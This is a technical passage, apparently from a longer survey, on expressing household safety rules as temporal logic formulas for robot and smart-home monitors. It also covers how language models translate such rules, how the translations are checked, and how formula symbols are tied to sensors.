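| G(carrying → lid_on) | violated | violated | violated |

The first formula checks only the first time anyone carries the container. Once the lid has been on for a single step, the formula permits everything afterwards. That is adequate for a robot that performs one short task. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, uses a formula of this kind, which requires the container to stay on the table until its lid is on. A monitor that runs in a home for months needs one of the other two formulas. The second follows a template from *AutoTap* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019), a tool for programming smart homes, and requires the lid to be on at the step just before each pick-up.

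For OVEN, the main decision is which event starts the ten-minute limit. Zhan and colleagues illustrate deadlines with G(oven_on → F[0,10] oven_off), which requires the oven to be off within ten minutes of any step at which it is on, and so forbids any roast that takes longer. Starting the limit when the food comes out allows long roasts, but a cook who bakes biscuits in batches would violate the rule by taking out one tray and putting in the next. The formula G(food_out → F[0,10](oven_off ∨ food_in)) fixes this by also allowing the cook to meet the deadline by putting more food in.

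The formula also relies on oven_off being a state. If it instead required the event of switching the oven off, a cook who switched it off just before opening the door would violate the rule, because no switch-off event would follow the door's opening.

STOVE limits how long a state may last. One weakness is that a person who looks into the kitchen briefly every four minutes keeps resetting the timer. NFPA advises against any absence while frying, so the rule for frying becomes G(frying → person_present).

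### Why "eventually" never raises an alarm

A natural first formula for a rule about switching things off is G(oven_on → F oven_off), which is a liveness property. No monitor can report a violation of it while the run continues, because the oven could always be switched off later.

Such formulas are still useful before a system starts running. *TAPInspector* (Yu and Liu, 2021) checks them by model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a finite model. An appliance that never switches off appears in the model as a loop of states that can repeat forever, which the program can find. In one of the paper's examples, a home has a rule that turns the heater off above 29°C. Another rule cuts the power to an outlet above 25°C, and the owner has mistakenly chosen the outlet that powers the temperature sensor's hub. As the room warms up, the hub loses power first, so the 29°C rule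 never fires and the heater stays on. A monitor of G(heater_on → F heater_off) would not report this failure.

During a run, the remedy is to set a deadline. Metric temporal logic (MTL) can express deadlines because it gives every step a time stamp. Formally, σ, i ⊨ F[a,b] φ exactly when φ holds at some step k ≥ i that comes between a and b units of time after step i.

If all steps have the same length, plain LTL can express a deadline too. With one-minute steps, OVEN becomes

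G(food_out → (oven_off ∨ X oven_off ∨ XX oven_off ∨ …))

with 11 alternatives, one for each minute from 0 to 10. With one-second steps it needs 601. For deadlines like these, MTL mainly saves the engineer from writing out the list and from rewriting it when the step length changes.

Zhang and colleagues avoid MTL by putting the clock into the propositions. Their tool keeps a countdown for statements such as "the food came out within the past ten minutes". If recently_out stands for that statement, OVEN becomes

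G(food_out → (recently_out W oven_off))

If the oven is still on after ten minutes, recently_out turns false and the formula fails. This is an ordinary LTL safety property, and it differs from the MTL version only when the cook takes out a second tray. In MTL each tray has its own deadline, but here the second tray restarts the countdown, so a cook who removes a tray every nine minutes can postpone the deadline indefinitely.

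Choosing a formula also means deciding how to treat a trace that ends early. If a recording of OVEN ends six minutes after the food came out, with the oven still on, the finite-trace reading makes F[0,10] oven_off false even though the cook had four minutes left. The checker that Zhan and colleagues apply to simulated runs treats unbounded responses the same way, counting a response as missing if the run ends before the required state appears.

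That convention can contradict the task itself. In one of the sample prompts in their paper, a language model must produce a plan that ends with the oven on and a saucepan on top of it, while following the rule G(oven_on → F oven_off). On a finite trace, an oven still on at the last step breaks that rule, so no finite plan can satisfy both the goal and the rule. An engineer could extend the task to include switching the oven off, or check the rule only over runs long enough to cover the clearing up.

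### Weak and strong until

The strong until p U q requires q to happen eventually, unlike the weak until p W q. Household rules often don't include that requirement.

A template from Zhan and colleagues shows the problem. Its English version is that an unplugged appliance must be off until someone plugs it in again, and its formula is

G(unplugged → (off U plugged_in))

If someone unplugs a toaster and puts it away for good, nothing dangerous has happened, but the formula requires someone to plug it in again. Replacing U ("until") with W ("weak until") removes that requirement.

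Step 3 of the procedure leads to an even simpler formula. An appliance is either plugged in or unplugged, so G(unplugged → (off W plugged_in)) is equivalent to G(unplugged → off). That is equivalent to G(on → ¬unplugged), which Zhan and colleagues list as a separate template, so their two templates express the same rule once the unwanted duty is removed.

Peng and colleagues chose weak until for this reason. With strong until, they point out, a robot that did nothing would count as unsafe, because it would never put on the lid. Of their 200 tasks, 144 have rules that use only G, and the 56 about lids and jars use both G and W. The published plain-text files write weak until as U, so a standard LTL program will check the wrong formula unless it is set to read U as weak until.

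Strong until also appears in the templates of Huang and colleagues. For a microwave that already holds a plate, they write

G(item_inside → X(¬insert_item U cleared))

The rule is meant to stop the robot from pushing a second plate into the microwave. But the formula also requires someone to empty the microwave before the run ends, so a robot whose whole task is to put one plate inside would fail. The robot may not be penalized in practice, because Huang and colleagues count a case only after the robot has fulfilled or violated the rule. Another team that used the formula without this counting method would get false alarms.

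Weak until also has a drawback, because it makes inactive robots look safe. Peng and colleagues tested three robot-control models without training them on the benchmark's demonstrations. The models were safe in 77.7% to 83.3% of runs but completed at most 1.8% of the tasks. In half to four-fifths of the safe runs, the robot never touched a relevant object.

The researchers kept the weak formulas and also reported the violation rate among runs in which the robot touched something. For one model, π0.5, that rate fell from 54% to 21% after training on safe demonstrations. The rate over all runs fell only from 22.3% to 17.5%, because the trained robot attempted far more. Counting activity separately is better than changing the operator, since a strong until would count inaction as a safety violation and make it harder to tell a useless robot from a dangerous one.

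### "Next" depends on the length of a step

What X requires depends on how long the engineer makes a step. Zhan and colleagues give this pair of formulas for a robot with a knife:

G(knife_held → X cut) ∧ G(cut → X knife_down)

In a plan with one action per step, the trace {knife_held}, {cut}, {knife_down} satisfies both formulas. If a monitor instead samples a real kitchen ten times a second, the robot holds the knife for several samples before the blade reaches the carrot, so it violates the first formula within a fifth of a second. Even in a plan, the second formula permits only one cut, because the knife must be down at the next step. If the purpose is to keep a robot from wandering around with a knife, a deadline in seconds, such as G(knife_held → F[0,60] knife_down), fits better. The right deadline depends on how much the robot has to chop.

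Their saucepan template, G(stove_on → X pan_on_stove), is meant to make the robot put a pan on the stove right after lighting it. But stove_on is a state, so the formula applies at every step while the stove is on. The pan has to stay in place until one step after someone turns the stove off, and a cook who lifts it to drain the pasta breaks the rule. A twin template requires a coffee pot in the same way. In a kitchen with both vessels, the two formulas together require the saucepan and the coffee pot to be on the stove at once. An engineer could start from the event of lighting the stove and accept either vessel:

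G(stove_lit → F[0,30] (pan_on_stove ∨ coffee_pot_on_stove ∨ stove_off))

An LTL formula without X keeps the same truth value if a monitor records every step of a trace three times, because U, W, F and G depend only on the order of changes. RAW MEAT, for example, gives the same verdict on {raw}, {wash}, {salad} whether the monitor samples once or ten times per second.

Long steps cause a different error, which affects formulas with and without X. If a step lasts a minute, a cook may wash and then touch raw meat within the same step, and the monitor records that step as {raw, wash}. The cook could touch salad a minute later without violating RAW MEAT, because the formula treats the wash as if it came after the meat. Steps should be short enough that two events whose order matters rarely fall in the same step.

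### Measured quantities and possible futures

An LTL monitor reports the same violation for a towel 99 cm from a heater as for a towel lying on the grille. In signal temporal logic (STL), the basic statements instead compare a measured signal with a threshold, as in distance ≥ 1 m, and the temporal operators have time bounds like those of MTL.

STL also assigns each formula a number called its robustness, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates the formula. Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, a system that controls robots through STL formulas, define it piece by piece:

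- For signal ≥ c, it is the signal minus c.
- For ¬φ, it is the robustness of φ with the sign reversed.
- For φ ∧ ψ, it is the smaller of the two values, and for φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- For G[a,b] φ, it is the smallest value of φ in the interval, and for F[a,b] φ the largest.

A run satisfies the formula if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. Suppose a heater is on for four minutes while a clothes horse drifts towards it, and the rule is G[0,3](distance ≥ 1), with distance in metres.

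| Minute | Distance | Distance minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 m | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.3 m | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 m | **−0.2** |
| 3 | 1.1 m | 0.1 |

The robustness of the run is the smallest value, −0.2, so the clothes horse came 20 cm too close. At minute 1 the margin had already shrunk from 80 cm to 30 cm, and a program monitoring it could have warned someone before the violation.

Torshizi and colleagues use the number both to steer the robot and to report to its planner which requirement failed, when and by how much. On 49 combinations of a task and a constraint, their robot completed the task without a violation 80% of the time. SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements, did so 14% of the time. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of STL alone.

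Robustness values are hard to compare across rules because they depend on the units used. If HEATER fails by 0.2 metres and an oven is 5°C above its limit, the combined value is −5 and the oven looks like the bigger problem. If distance is measured in centimetres instead, HEATER fails by 20 and looks worse than the oven. Before combining rules, an engineer has to scale each quantity by deciding how many degrees are as bad as a centimetre.

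LTL, MTL and STL formulas describe a single run, while branching-time logics describe a tree of possible continuations. The best known, computation tree logic (CTL), puts A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path") in front of each temporal operator. For example, AG(burner_on → EF burner_off) means that whenever a burner is lit, there is some way to turn it off. LTL can't express this, because it concerns continuations that may never happen. A monitor can't evaluate it from a single run either, so checking it requires a model or a simulator.

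Zhan and colleagues use CTL to check simulated runs. A language model can produce different actions from the same prompt, so they sample several runs, merge those that begin the same way into a tree, and check the rules on the whole tree. They use only the A operators, which require a property to hold on all paths. For rules like those in this section's tables, this gives the same verdict as checking an LTL formula on each run separately, but is faster. For 100 runs, checking the tree took 0.82 seconds, while the separate checks took 18 seconds. "All paths" covers only the sampled paths, so the tree could easily miss a dangerous sequence that the model produces once in a thousand attempts.

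### How many rules fit a few templates

Zhang and colleagues studied whether a small set of patterns can express what ordinary people want from a smart home. They asked 71 Americans with internet-connected devices to imagine a house with 27 such devices and write ten statements about it, preferably five that should always be true and five that should never be true. Half of the participants first saw four examples. The team derived seven templates from the answers. Two researchers sorted the statements independently, then settled their disagreements.

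| Template | One version as a formula | Share, no examples shown | Share, examples shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state always or never holds | G p | 40.6% | 14.7% |
| An event never happens | G ¬e | 24.1% | 14.5% |
| A state lasts more or less than a given time | G ¬(p has held for t) | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| States always or never occur together | G ¬(p ∧ q) | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A state always or never holds during another | G(q → p) | 1.6% | 7.5% |
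| An event happens only or never during a state | G(X e → p) | 26.3% | 40.7% |
| An event always or never follows another within a given time | G(e → (e was recent W f)) | 5.3% | 13.8% |

Together, the seven templates cover about 99% of the statements in each group. But the researchers built the templates from these same statements, so the figure doesn't show how well the templates would fit new ones. The wording of the task also favored statements with "always" and "never". Seeing examples raised the share of statements that fit the two templates involving time, from 6.2% among people who saw none to 21.3% among people who did.

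All seven templates produce safety properties, so a monitor can detect every violation. One participant's statement, that the stove should always be off if no one is home, closely resembles STOVE. HEATER, LID and OVEN fit templates directly, and STOVE fits if the system treats "burner on and nobody there" as one state.

RAW MEAT fits none of AutoTap's templates. The closest one would ban touching salad within, say, 20 minutes of touching raw meat, but a cook could comply by waiting 20 minutes without washing their hands. An expert can still enter the correct formula, because AutoTap accepts any safety property written in LTL.

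In a second study, 78 people tried to express household goals either as properties or as the usual trigger-action rules. The property group did better on all 14 tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on five. In one task, a robot vacuum kept getting caught on the cord of an open curtain. A complete solution takes two trigger-action rules, one for the vacuum starting and one for the curtain opening, and under 5% of people wrote both. One property also solves the problem, and over 55% wrote a correct one. A common mistake was choosing "always occur together" instead of "never", which would start the vacuum whenever the curtain opened.

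Later work has tested whether people can use such templates. In *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023) surveyed 447 smart-home users on templates from AutoTap and a similar tool. In some scenarios over 90% of participants wrote a suitable property, and in others nobody did. The template's wording mattered a great deal. According to the paper's slides, participants who wanted their windows closed in the rain filled in one template correctly 97% of the time and another 37% of the time. For a dryer that should stay quiet during video calls, the figures were 75% and 12%.

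## Translating everyday language into formulas and checking the result

An engineer can choose formulas for ten household rules in an afternoon, but residents keep adding rules in their own words and manuals contain hundreds more, so researchers use language models to translate the sentences into formulas. Large models usually produce output that looks like LTL. Checking whether a well-formed formula means the same as the original sentence is much harder.

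### Five steps from sentence to formula

Most translation systems follow some or all of the same steps. For RAW MEAT they look like this:

1. Replace the object phrases with placeholders. "After touching raw meat, touch no ready-to-eat food before washing your hands" becomes "After p1, no p2 before p3".
2. Generate the formula. The model writes G(p1 → (¬p2 W p3)).
3. Restore the names. The program looks up which propositions the placeholders stand for and gets G(raw → (¬salad W wash)).
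4. Check the syntax. A parser confirms that the brackets match and that every operator has the right number of operands.
5. Test the meaning, with automata, with example traces or by asking a person.

Placeholders help because many rules share a pattern. A model that can translate "After p1, no p2 before p3" can do so whether p1 is about chicken or paint stripper.

Restoring the names can be hard because a rule may not use the same words as the proposition it refers to. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that scores the translation steps separately. In its warehouse scenario, "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" has to become search(wine_glass). In a home, "anything that can burn" has to become flammable_near. If the model makes up a new proposition instead, such as combustible_close,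 no sensor will supply its value. English and colleagues call this step grounding, although it only picks a name from a list. Using sensor readings to determine whether the named proposition is true is a separate problem.

### Constraining and guiding the model

A language model writes a formula one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens. Grammar-constrained decoding gives zero probability to every token that would break the grammar. After "G(raw →", the next token can be an opening bracket, a ¬, a temporal operator or a proposition, but not a closing bracket or ∧. If the grammar also lists the permitted propositions, the model can't invent new ones.

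Making a model follow a formula grammar improves the form of its output more than the meaning. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that can run on a local computer, which would suit a household that doesn't want to send its rules to a company. With Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, putting the grammar in the prompt and enforcing it during decoding raised the share of well-formed formulas from 51.4% to 85.7%, but the share with the right meaning fell slightly, from 31.4% to 27.1%.

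Retrieved examples had a much larger effect on whether the formulas had the right meaning. The program stores pairs of sentences and formulas, finds the stored sentences most similar to the new one, and adds those pairs to the prompt. With these examples, Mistral-Nemo got 67.1% right. The stored pairs use placeholders, so the search matches mainly on sentence structure.

The examples also affect how the system interprets ambiguous rules. Suppose a resident writes, "Whenever the smoke alarm and the gas alarm do not work, keep the stove off." This could mean that the stove must stay off if either alarm fails, or only if both do. Andresel and colleagues found that their system interpreted a sentence of this form according to the stored example, and that changing the example changed the output. An engineer can therefore choose examples that apply the cautious reading throughout a home, but a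 careless example would apply a lax reading just as consistently.

A third method has the model produce an intermediate representation, which fixed rules then convert into LTL. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, call theirs OnionL and their system Req2LTL. The model first finds the outermost layer of the sentence, such as "always" or "in this operating mode". It then splits the rest at words such as "if", "and" and "until", and continues until only simple statements remain. For "When the oven is on, keep the door shut until someone puts on mitts", the result is a tree:

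- always
  - if: oven_on
  - then: until
    - not door_open
    - mitts_on

On 112 requirements for spacecraft control software, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 43.8% right when simply asked for a formula and 88.4% with Req2LTL. Accuracy fell to 65.2% when Ma and colleagues removed the tree but kept the rest of the system. Fixed rules convert the tree into LTL, so every output is well-formed, but a badly nested tree still produces a formula with the wrong meaning.

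Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, use a stilted kind of English as the intermediate form instead of a tree. RAW MEAT would read "always, if raw, then not salad weakly until wash". They also trained their model by rewarding outputs that passed automatic checks. Translating straight to LTL reduced accuracy from 27.8% to 16.7%.

### Comparing formulas with automata

Two formulas φ and ψ mean the same if exactly the same traces satisfy them. A program can't try every trace, because there are infinitely many, but it can ask whether any trace satisfies

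φ ∧ ¬ψ  or  ¬φ ∧ ψ

The formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if no trace satisfies either φ ∧ ¬ψ or ψ ∧ ¬φ. To check this, a program such as Spot, a widely used LTL library, converts each of these combined formulas into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads an infinite trace and accepts it if a run passes through marked states infinitely often. Because there are finitely many states, such a run must visit at least one marked state infinitely often. The program therefore searches for a marked state that is reachable from the start and lies on a loop. If it finds one, the path to that state and the loop together give a trace on which φ and ψ disagree.

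Suppose a model translates RAW MEAT with strong until, as G(raw → (¬salad U wash)). Let φ be the correct formula, which uses weak until (W), and let ψ be the model's version. The search finds that {raw} followed by { } forever satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ. In this trace the cook touches meat, never washes and never touches salad, which RAW MEAT allows and the model's formula forbids. No trace satisfies ¬φ ∧ ψ, because strong until implies weak until, so the model's formula is too strict but never too lax.

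Whether two formulas are equivalent can depend on whether traces end. G F door_closed and F G door_closed differ over infinite traces, since a door that opens and closes forever satisfies only the first. Over finite traces, both require the door to be closed at the last step. An engineer should therefore compare formulas under the trace semantics that the monitor will use.

Comparing meanings also helps when a model gives several different answers. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a planning system for robots, samples several formulas for the same sentence, groups the equivalent ones and chooses a formula from the largest group. Suppose nine attempts at MICROWAVE produce:

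| Formula | Attempts |
|---|---|
| G(running → F ¬metal_inside) | 4 |
| G(running → ¬metal_inside) | 3 |
| G(metal_inside → ¬running) | 2 |

If votes are counted by exact text, the first formula wins, but it lets the microwave run with a fork inside as long as someone eventually removes the fork. The other two formulas are equivalent, so counting by meaning combines their votes, and they win five to four.

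Voting can't correct a mistake the model makes nearly every time. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate each of 15 software requirements five times. On the hardest requirement, four of the six models failed all five attempts.

A new rule has no reference formula to compare its translation with. A program can still check that some trace satisfies the formula and that some trace violates it, which excludes contradictions and formulas that are always true. Quansah and Bonnah found that these two checks and the syntax check together caught only 28.4% of their system's errors. About 86% of its outputs passed all three, but only about a third of those were correct. The formula G(metal_inside → running), which wrongly requires the microwave to run whenever there is metal in it, would also pass all three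 checks.

Checking several rules together finds some further errors. Andresel and colleagues gave their system three requirements that contradict each other: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The checker reported the conflict, which led the researchers to a translation error in the formulas. The system had translated "no request shall be granted" as a ban on making requests.

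### Why reported accuracies differ so much

Published translation accuracies range from 27.8% to 100%, mostly because the tests differ. For one of the newest tests, described in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated formulas at random and had language models phrase them in English.

| Source | Sentences | What counts as correct | Result |
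|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Short benchmark sentences with placeholders | Text identical to the reference | 94.5–96.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | 112 aerospace requirements | Two experts agree that the meaning matches | 88.4% |
| English and colleagues | Sentences from 43 templates | Meaning matches the reference | 100% with placeholders, 46–60% with names restored |
| Bayat and colleagues | 5,900 sentences with placeholders, from 897 distinct formulas | Equivalent to the reference | 69.0% |
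| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 requirements from real software documents | Manual judgment that the formula fits | 63–83% depending on the model, 17–100% depending on the requirement |
| Quansah and Bonnah | Requirements from 13 fields, with definitions of the propositions | Equivalent to the reference | 27.8% |

The results from the first three sources and the last are for either the best system tested or the source's own system. Newcomb and Ochoa's figures are for first attempts.

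The scoring method explains little of the range in scores. Requiring identical text is the strictest test in the table, since it rejects G ¬(running ∧ metal_inside) as a translation of MICROWAVE if the reference is the equivalent G(running → ¬metal_inside). Yet some of the highest scores were measured this way, because the sentences are easy. They average 15.3 tokens, and 9.8% have two or more layers of nesting, compared with 43.7 tokens and 63.2% for the aerospace requirements. Ma and colleagues also left out requirements with explicit time limits, which they considered beyond LTL, so OVEN would not have been in their test.

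Names account for more of the difference. The best system in the VLTL-Bench test made no mistakes when given the placeholders, but produced the right formula only 46% to 60% of the time when it had to find them and restore the names itself. In Quansah and Bonnah's test, where systems must choose propositions from a list of definitions, general-purpose models often used names that weren't on the list.

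Quansah and Bonnah's specialized system, which has 3 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best of these three large models scored 15.4%. All three date from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how well models from late 2026 would do.

A translation system can score higher when test sentences resemble its stored examples. English and colleagues took 36 of their 43 templates from an earlier benchmark called nl2spec. Andresel and colleagues tested their system on those 36 sentences and found that 15 had the same structure as one of their stored examples. The system translated 75% of the sentences correctly with those examples available and 50% without them. The lower score rose to 63.9% when the researchers also accepted other reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. One of the 36 sentences was not comprehensible English.

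Bayat and colleagues tested much newer models on VLTL-Bench's distinct formulas, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored between 69% and 76%. A small T5 model that others had trained for this kind of translation scored 100%. With only 42 distinct formulas, each one is worth 2.4 percentage points, so a handful of unusual or ambiguous sentences could explain most of the gap.

### What makes a sentence hard

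Bayat and colleagues used their larger benchmark to find out which features of a rule predict failure. For each of five models, they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. The table shows the combined coefficients as the change in the odds of a correct translation for each one-standard-deviation increase in a feature.

| Feature | Coefficient | Change in the odds |
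|---|---|---|
| Size of the smallest Büchi automaton found for the formula | −0.815 | −56% |
| Size of the shortest equivalent formula in the benchmark | −0.438 | −35% |
| Number of temporal operators nested inside one another | −0.257 | −23% |
| Length of the English sentence | −0.090 | −9% |

Sentence length matters least, and its effect was statistically significant for only one of the five models. So a long list of things to keep away from a heater should be easier to translate than a short sentence with several conditions on the order of events.

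By these measures most household rules are easy. MICROWAVE has five symbols and one temporal operator, while the largest formula in the benchmark has 80 symbols and the deepest has nine nested temporal operators. OVEN is an exception if the engineer writes out its deadline in one-minute steps, because the formula then has ten X operators nested inside a G. It is safer to have the model write F[0,10] oven_off and let a program expand it.

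The test sentences contained many errors. Reviewers rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. They inspected only sentences that every model got wrong, so some faulty paraphrases may remain where a model matched the reference by luck.

Rules about permission cause trouble that formula size doesn't predict. Newcomb and Ochoa's hardest requirement allows a manual override except under two conditions, and only 5 of 30 attempts got it right. A household version would be "You may light the stove except when the gas alarm is sounding." The typical mistake has this form:

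G(¬gas_alarm → may_light)

This allows the stove to be lit when the alarm is silent but restricts nothing when it sounds. A monitor needs the ban G(gas_alarm → ¬stove_lit). By contrast, all 30 attempts succeeded on a requirement about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens. The researchers had rated this requirement hard, but its wording closely follows the structure of the formula.

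### A test on household rules

Zhan and colleagues ran the test most relevant to homes. They gave models the plain-English versions of their household rules, along with the available objects and states, and used Spot to compare each output with the experts' formula. The rules include invariants, which are prohibitions and conditional prohibitions such as keeping liquids away from electronics, and ordering rules, such as eventually switching off an appliance.

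| Model | All rules | Ordering rules | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 94.9% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 96.8% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 95.9% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 99.3% | 36.7% |

Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored about 1% or less. DeepSeek's lead over Claude is doubtful, because the percentages cover only answers in the requested format. DeepSeek gave such answers on 93.3% of tasks and Claude on 99.7%. If the remaining tasks counted as failures, and every task had about the same number of rules, Claude would lead by roughly 82% to 79%.

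GPT-5's result is odd because invariants have simpler formulas than ordering rules, and GPT-5 made no syntax errors on either. It handles "eventually" almost perfectly, so it is unlikely to have trouble with "never".

Some mismatches may come from the choice of propositions. In the English version of one template, the robot must not place a fire source next to something flammable, while the formula contains next_to(Flammable, Fire_Source). A model that follows the English word order would write next_to(heater, curtain) instead of next_to(curtain, heater). Both describe the same situation, but an equivalence checker treats them as unrelated propositions unless someone specifies that they are equivalent. The same applies to "off" and "not on". An engineer can prevent these false mismatches by adding an assumption α, such as G(off ↔ ¬on), and testing α ∧ φ ∧ ¬ψ and α ∧ ¬φ ∧ ψ.

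Other mismatches would be real errors. "Do not place" can describe an act, so a model might write a formula that forbids only moving a curtain towards a heater that is on. That formula would allow someone to switch the heater on when a curtain was already hanging near it, which is the danger HEATER is meant to prevent. A count of mismatches doesn't distinguish this error from a harmless difference in word order.

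The planning results suggest that GPT-5 can follow the rules. GPT-5 reached the goal in 68.2% of its plans and did so safely in 67.7%, so about 99% of the successful plans were safe, the same share as for DeepSeek. But the planning prompts gave the rules as formulas, so these results don't show how well GPT-5 understood the rules in English.

All four models in the table date from 2025. Bayat and colleagues tested newer models, but on abstract formulas instead of household rules, so those scores of 45% to 69% can't be compared with the table's. When they replaced the placeholders with instructions for a robot moving between colored regions, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell to 48.4%. Today's strongest models may do better on both tests.

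### From laboratory manuals to monitors

The closest measured example of turning manuals into monitors comes from chemistry laboratories. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collected 203 rules: 71 from safety manuals, 62 from standard hazard statements about chemicals, 50 written by experts for robots, and 20 from reference works on chemical safety. Paraphrasing brought the total to 812 examples, which five annotators reviewed.

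Their system does not write LTL. It fills in a form with six fields, and a compiler uses the form to select and configure a ready-made check. One of their examples, about hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite (the active ingredient of bleach), is close to BLEACH:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it applies to | Pour, transfer, mix |
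| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block the action |

The form prevents a model from misplacing a bracket or swapping the operators U (until) and W (weak until), but the model can still choose the wrong type.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on unfamiliar writing by training it on three of the four sources and testing it on the fourth, repeating this for each source. It identified the relevant actions well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false answers) of 79.4 out of 100, but it reproduced the exact condition for only 23.1% of rules. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since the researchers note that a comparison of wording can treat "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" as different. The compiled checks can also work with an imperfect condition if the system has recognized the right actions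 and substances.

Yang and colleagues report that unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of simulated runs when an 8-billion-parameter model with no training on laboratory rules translated the rules into monitors. After that training, the same model's monitors lowered the figure to 23.8%. With monitors from a simple program that matches text patterns, unsafe events occurred in 34.2% of runs, about ten percentage points more than with the trained model.

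A separate test used 70 scripted dangers and included a setup without any safety layer. That setup was credited with catching 7 dangers, the trained translator's monitors with 41, and monitors built from the human annotations with 54. Imperfect translation therefore led to 13 fewer catches. The 16 dangers that the annotation-based monitors missed needed kinds of checks that the system doesn't have, such as tracking a reaction that gives off heat, so no translator could have caught them.

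A household version would face a similar limit. The 15 types of rule in LabGuard include fire safety, storage and the order of steps, but none concerns supervising a child, so even a perfect translation of BATH would not fit any of them.

### Checks by people

Someone who knows the rule's purpose has to confirm the translation, but showing them the formula is a poor way to do it. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Ben Greenman, Sam Saarinen, Tim Nelson and Shriram Krishnamurthi studied how people misunderstand LTL, using three rounds of written surveys and one in which people thought aloud. Both students and researchers in formal methods and robotics made systematic mistakes. Some left out the G because they assumed that a formula applies at every step. Others read U as if it were W. People made the most errors when translating English into LTL, which is what they have to do to write a rule.

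Bayat and colleagues show the user an English version instead. A fixed procedure turns the formula back into a sentence, with "always" for G and "until" for U, and the user approves the sentence before the system acts on it. A language model adds an explanation, but the user approves the fixed translation, which can't hide a mistake the way a fluent explanation might. The translation can still be ambiguous, because English is. If the formula for RAW MEAT contains a strong until, the sentence reads "no salad until you have washed", and few people would suspect that the formula also requires them to wash.

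Example traces avoid this problem because they describe what happens in the kitchen or bathroom, and anyone can judge whether that is acceptable. Suppose a model has proposed four formulas for BATH. In the table, "child" means that a small child is in the bath, and "adult" means that an adult is in the room.

| Formula | Adult stays throughout: { }, {child, adult}, { } | Adult fetches a towel: {child, adult}, {child}, {child, adult} | Adult cleans the empty bath: {adult} |
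|---|---|---|---|
| child → adult | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| G(adult → child) | allowed | allowed | **forbidden** |
| G(child → F adult) | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| G(child → adult) | allowed | **forbidden** | allowed |
| *A parent's answer* | *allowed* | *forbidden* | *allowed* |

Only the last formula matches the parent's judgment on all three stories. The first lacks the G operator, so it checks only the first step. The second has the implication backwards, and the third is satisfied as long as an adult comes back. The towel story, which resembles an incident CPSC describes, reveals all three errors.

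Some traces fail to distinguish between different formulas. VLTL-Bench supplies one acceptable and one unacceptable trace for each template. If the traces for BATH were {child, adult} and {child}, the first and third formulas would both pass. The equivalence test is a better way to choose traces, because whenever two candidate formulas differ, it produces a trace that satisfies one but not the other. Andresel and colleagues describe LLMon, a tool that uses such traces to let people settle what an ambiguous requirement means.

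The method can only select from formulas that someone has proposed. None of the four candidates mentions an older brother or sister, so a trace that distinguishes between these formulas would not prompt the parent to say whether a ten-year-old counts as company.

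## Connecting the symbols in a formula to sensors

A monitor for HEATER reads two symbols, heater_on and flammable_near, and another program determines at every step whether each one is true. The definition this program uses to compute an atomic proposition from sensor readings or simulator state is called a grounding. If the program labels a nearby curtain as part of the wall, it computes flammable_near as false, and the monitor raises no alarm however good the formula is.

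### HEATER, from camera to proposition

The simpler symbol, heater_on, can be set using a smart plug that measures the heater's power draw. The program can treat anything above, say, 50 watts as "on". But a thermostat cuts the power when the room is warm, even though the heater is still hot and will soon restart by itself. The program should therefore keep heater_on true for a while after the power drops.

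Computing flammable_near takes four steps:

1. Detect the objects. A vision model finds the objects in a camera image and labels each one, for example as "curtain" or "heater".
2. Estimate the distance between the heater and each object, for example with a depth camera.
3. Apply a threshold, such as 1 metre.
4. Decide whether "flammable" covers the objects inside the threshold.

The proposition is true exactly when some object o satisfies flammable(o) ∧ distance(o, heater) < 1 m.

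The distance has to be measured between the objects' nearest surfaces. A sofa two metres long can have its centre 1.8 metres from the heater and its near end only 80 centimetres away. In a simulator, Huang and colleagues compute this distance from the exact shapes of the objects. But a camera captures only the sides that face it, so it may miss a blanket hanging down the back of an armchair.

Zhan and colleagues write one version of the rule with a hazard radius, which the engineer has to choose. If measurements can be off by 10 centimetres, a towel at 95 centimetres may appear to be at 1.05 metres. A threshold of 1.1 metres would catch it, but would also cause some alarms about towels that are a safe distance away. An object right at the threshold can also make the proposition switch repeatedly between true and false. A common remedy is to use two thresholds, so that flammable_near becomes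 true below 1.1 metres and false again only above 1.2 metres.

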